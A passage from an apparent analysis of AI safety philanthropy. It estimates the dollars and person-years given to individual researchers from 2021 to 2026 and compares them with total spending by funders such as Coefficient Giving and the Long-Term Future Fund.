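The 2021 figure is nine people multiplied by $73,330, the average for the four researchers in the July 2021 report. For 2022 and 2023, the money in the Long-Term Future Fund's lists is counted, like the people, in the year of the award. For 2024 and later, individuals are assumed to have received the same share as in the fund's last list, 38 to 39 percent.

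Counting people who received more than one award only once lowers the number of people funded but doesn't change the total spending. Bloom, for example, counts as one person, but all three of Bloom's awards, worth $152,000 together, count toward the total.

The Long-Term Future Fund provided nearly all of the money in 2022 and a little over half in 2023. By 2026, more than half came from BlueDot, which had made only 27 tiny grants before that year.

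Lightcone Commons could change the 2026 total more than any funder in the table. It now expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, more than twice the $20 million that seemed likely at launch. If individuals receive between 2 and 18 percent of that, the shares used in the earlier projection, they would get between $0.9 million (about 4 people) and $8.1 million (about 93 people). The higher figure would make 2026 a record year for both the number of individual researchers funded and the dollars they received.

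### Person-years and the size of the field

The Long-Term Future Fund's full-time stipends cost about $91,000 per person-year in 2023–24. At that rate, the $4.8 million for 2023 paid for about 53 person-years, or an average of seven months for each of the 91 people. The estimate ranges from 41 person-years, using the low dollar estimate and $91,000 per person-year, to 79, using the high dollar estimate and the median annual rate of $80,000.

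At least 15 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 52 grantees got their awards between October and December 2023, so they probably did much of their work in 2024. Some of the money also paid for computing, so 53 is slightly too high.

The same division would overstate the work funded in 2025. John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor account for $690,000 of that year's $1.6 million. At $91,000 per person-year, that would pay for more than seven person-years, but three people can do at most three in a year. The rest of the money would pay for about 10 more, for a total of about 13.

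*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 604 full-time people worked on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Apart from a couple of researchers listed by name, the estimate covers only staff at organisations and research groups, so individuals on grants have to be added. Thirteen person-years of grant-funded work would be about 2 percent of technical work (13 out of 617) and a little over 1 percent of the whole field.

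The share was probably much higher in 2023. In the analysis, the number of technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, which implies about 412 in 2023. Adding the 53 person-years makes 465, of which individuals contributed about 11 percent. The comparison is rough because the model uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, which overstates the field's size in earlier years.

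The 2025 count of technical staff may be too low. It relies on team pages, LinkedIn and a judgement about each organisation's research output. One reader noted that new versions of the dataset kept raising the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, not 30. If the true number of technical staff was twice as high, individuals did about 1 percent of the work in 2025.

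### What the published spending totals include

A detailed tally of AI safety spending for 2024 comes to $111.2 million, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a total of $566 million for 2025, but the two totals measure different things.

| Millions of dollars | Tally for 2024 | Manifund's figures for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 409 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 35 |
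| Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | left out | 105 |
| Schmidt Sciences | left out | 10 |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| US National Science Foundation, OpenAI's fast grants, AI Safety Fund and Future of Life Institute | 27.9 | left out |
| Other | 1.0 | |
| **Total** | **111.2** | **566.2** |

The 2024 tally is meant to include only research on risks from advanced AI. For example, it includes $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.86 million round and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million.

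Manifund's 2025 figures cover a wider range of grants. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the total of all grants on the public lists of two of its funds. Navigating Transformative AI made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund (for global catastrophic risks) made 43 worth $85 million. The second fund's scope includes events on effective altruism as well as AI. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. It also leaves some grants out of its public lists, so the true total could be above or below $409 million.

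The bulletin's mid-2026 version listed $400 million for Coefficient Giving and about $550 million in total. The later version differs mainly because Coefficient Giving added grants to its lists and Manifund raised its estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund from $10 million to $15 million.

Two amounts can be subtracted from the 2025 total. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund, so that money is in both funders' figures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI, so about $4.9 million went to other causes. This leaves about $560 million. Some of the $60 million from Longview, which mostly advises other donors, may also overlap with other rows, but there is no public list to check.

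The 2024 tally also counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving contributed to the National Science Foundation's programme and regularly donated to the Long-Term Future Fund. These amounts are probably a few million dollars at most.

### The share in 2024

In the 2024 tally, the Long-Term Future Fund accounts for 3.6 percent of spending and Manifund for 1.3 percent. These figures, which sum to 4.9 percent, don't measure the share that went to individuals, because both funders gave most of their money to organisations, students and other kinds of work, and a few individuals received money from larger funders.

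The Long-Term Future Fund's figure for 2024 may cover mostly 2023. It is based on $5.4 million, which matches, after rounding, the $5,363,105 that Zhang and colleagues report for May 2023 to March 2024. If that was the source, eight of the eleven months were in 2023.

Individuals received $2.8 million by the best estimate, which is 2.5 percent of $111.2 million. The low and high estimates put the share at 1.3 and 3.7 percent. So individuals received about half of what the two funders' percentages suggest.

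### The share in 2025, with companies and governments

In 2025 individuals received $1.6 million of about $560 million in AI safety spending, or 0.29 percent. The totals for 2024 and 2025 both exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and only the 2024 total includes any government programme.

No company publishes its safety budget, so an estimate has to start from staff numbers. The field growth analysis lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90. If each earns $400,000 and costs the company twice that, including benefits, offices and computing, the four companies would spend $72 million a year.

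That could easily be too low, since one large experiment can cost more than a researcher's salary. The staff numbers are also uncertain. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, the same arithmetic gives $240 million.

For governments, the analysis counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At an assumed $200,000 each, they cost $27 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $35 million) brings the total to about $62 million, although some of the project's money came from companies and philanthropic funders.

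| Change to the 2025 calculation | Individuals' share |
|---|---|
| None ($1.6 million of $560 million) | 0.29% |
| Low estimate for individuals ($1.1 million) | 0.20% |
| High estimate for individuals ($2.8 million) | 0.50% |
| Add Foresight's $5 million, with 18 percent for individuals | 0.44% |
| Leave out Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund | 0.34% |
| Count only $63.6 million for Coefficient Giving, as in 2024 | 0.75% |
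| Add companies at $72 million | 0.25% |
| Add companies at $240 million | 0.20% |
| Add governments at $62 million | 0.26% |
| Add companies at $72 million and governments | 0.23% |

The share depends most on which of Coefficient Giving's grants count as AI safety, and second on the number of individuals funded. Using Coefficient Giving's 2024 amount is an extreme test, because its giving surely grew, but it shows how much a narrower definition could matter. Company and government spending matters less, because even $240 million is small compared with what philanthropic funders gave in 2025.

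The same additions make more difference in 2024. Adding $72 million for companies and $27 million for government staff raises the total to about $210 million and lowers the share from 2.5 to 1.3 percent. Those staff numbers are from 2025, so the true share was probably a little higher.

### Did the share fall?

It almost certainly fell between 2023 and 2025, but for different reasons in each year.

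The same four funders, counted under similar definitions, spent about $82 million on AI safety in both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 total included about $46 million from Coefficient Giving, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed together, $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and $1.6 million from Manifund. Money for individuals fell from $4.8 million in 2023 to $2.8 million in 2024, so their share dropped from 5.9 to 3.4 percent. Nearly all of the decline came from the end of Lightspeed Grants.

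The Survival and Flourishing Fund now reports on its website that it gave $41 million in 2024, about twice the size of the round counted in the tally. If two-thirds of that went to AI safety, the four funders spent $96 million on AI safety and individuals received 2.9 percent of it. Growth in other spending would then explain a small part of the fall in their share.

From 2024 to 2025, money for individuals fell by another 43 percent, to $1.6 million, as the Long-Term Future Fund wound down. If total spending had stayed at $111.2 million, their share would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.4 percent. The rest of the apparent drop, from 1.4 to 0.29 percent, comes from the larger total. There is no good way to separate real growth in that total from the change in definition, but some of the growth was real, since Longview's giving more than doubled. If all AI safety spending had doubled, the share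 would have been about 0.7 percent.

Individuals likely received fewer dollars in 2025 than in 2024, because the Long-Term Future Fund's total giving fell by about $4 million and the known increases at other funders went mostly to organisations. The fall isn't certain, since the estimates for the two years have overlapping ranges.

For 2026 the direction reverses. Individuals' money recovered to about $4.2 million, close to its 2023 level, and any further decline in their share would come entirely from growth in everything else. Manifund's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion:

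| Funder | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $53 million |

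On these forecasts, individuals would receive 0.23 percent of AI safety spending without Lightcone Commons. Its first round would raise their share to between 0.28 and 0.66 percent, still far below the 2.5 percent they received in 2024.

The forecasts are unstable. Between the two versions of the bulletin, the forecast for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million, while the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubled. The OpenAI Foundation has published no list of its AI safety grants. The largest forecast has better support, because Coefficient Giving staff also expect about $1 billion of AI grantmaking in 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Company commitments, such as Nvidia's $250 million of computing over five years for research on AI agents in Britain, would be additional.

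Much of the new money comes in grants too large for any individual. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, its largest ever for AI safety, is more than nine times what all the funders in the first table gave individual researchers over six years. Some of those researchers benefit from this growth as employees or founders. Timaeus, for example, grew out of a project funded by Manifund's regrantors and has merged with Resolution. Researchers who take this path leave the strict count because their work succeeded, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that funders have lost interest in the people they used to support.

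Limited staff time also favours large grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants. Divided among 60 grantmakers, the $560 million for 2025 comes to about $9.3 million each. A grantmaker who gave that away in $40,000 stipends would have to choose more than 230 researchers a year.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, individual researchers would need about $1.2 million more each year to keep the 0.29 percent share of AI safety spending they had in 2025.
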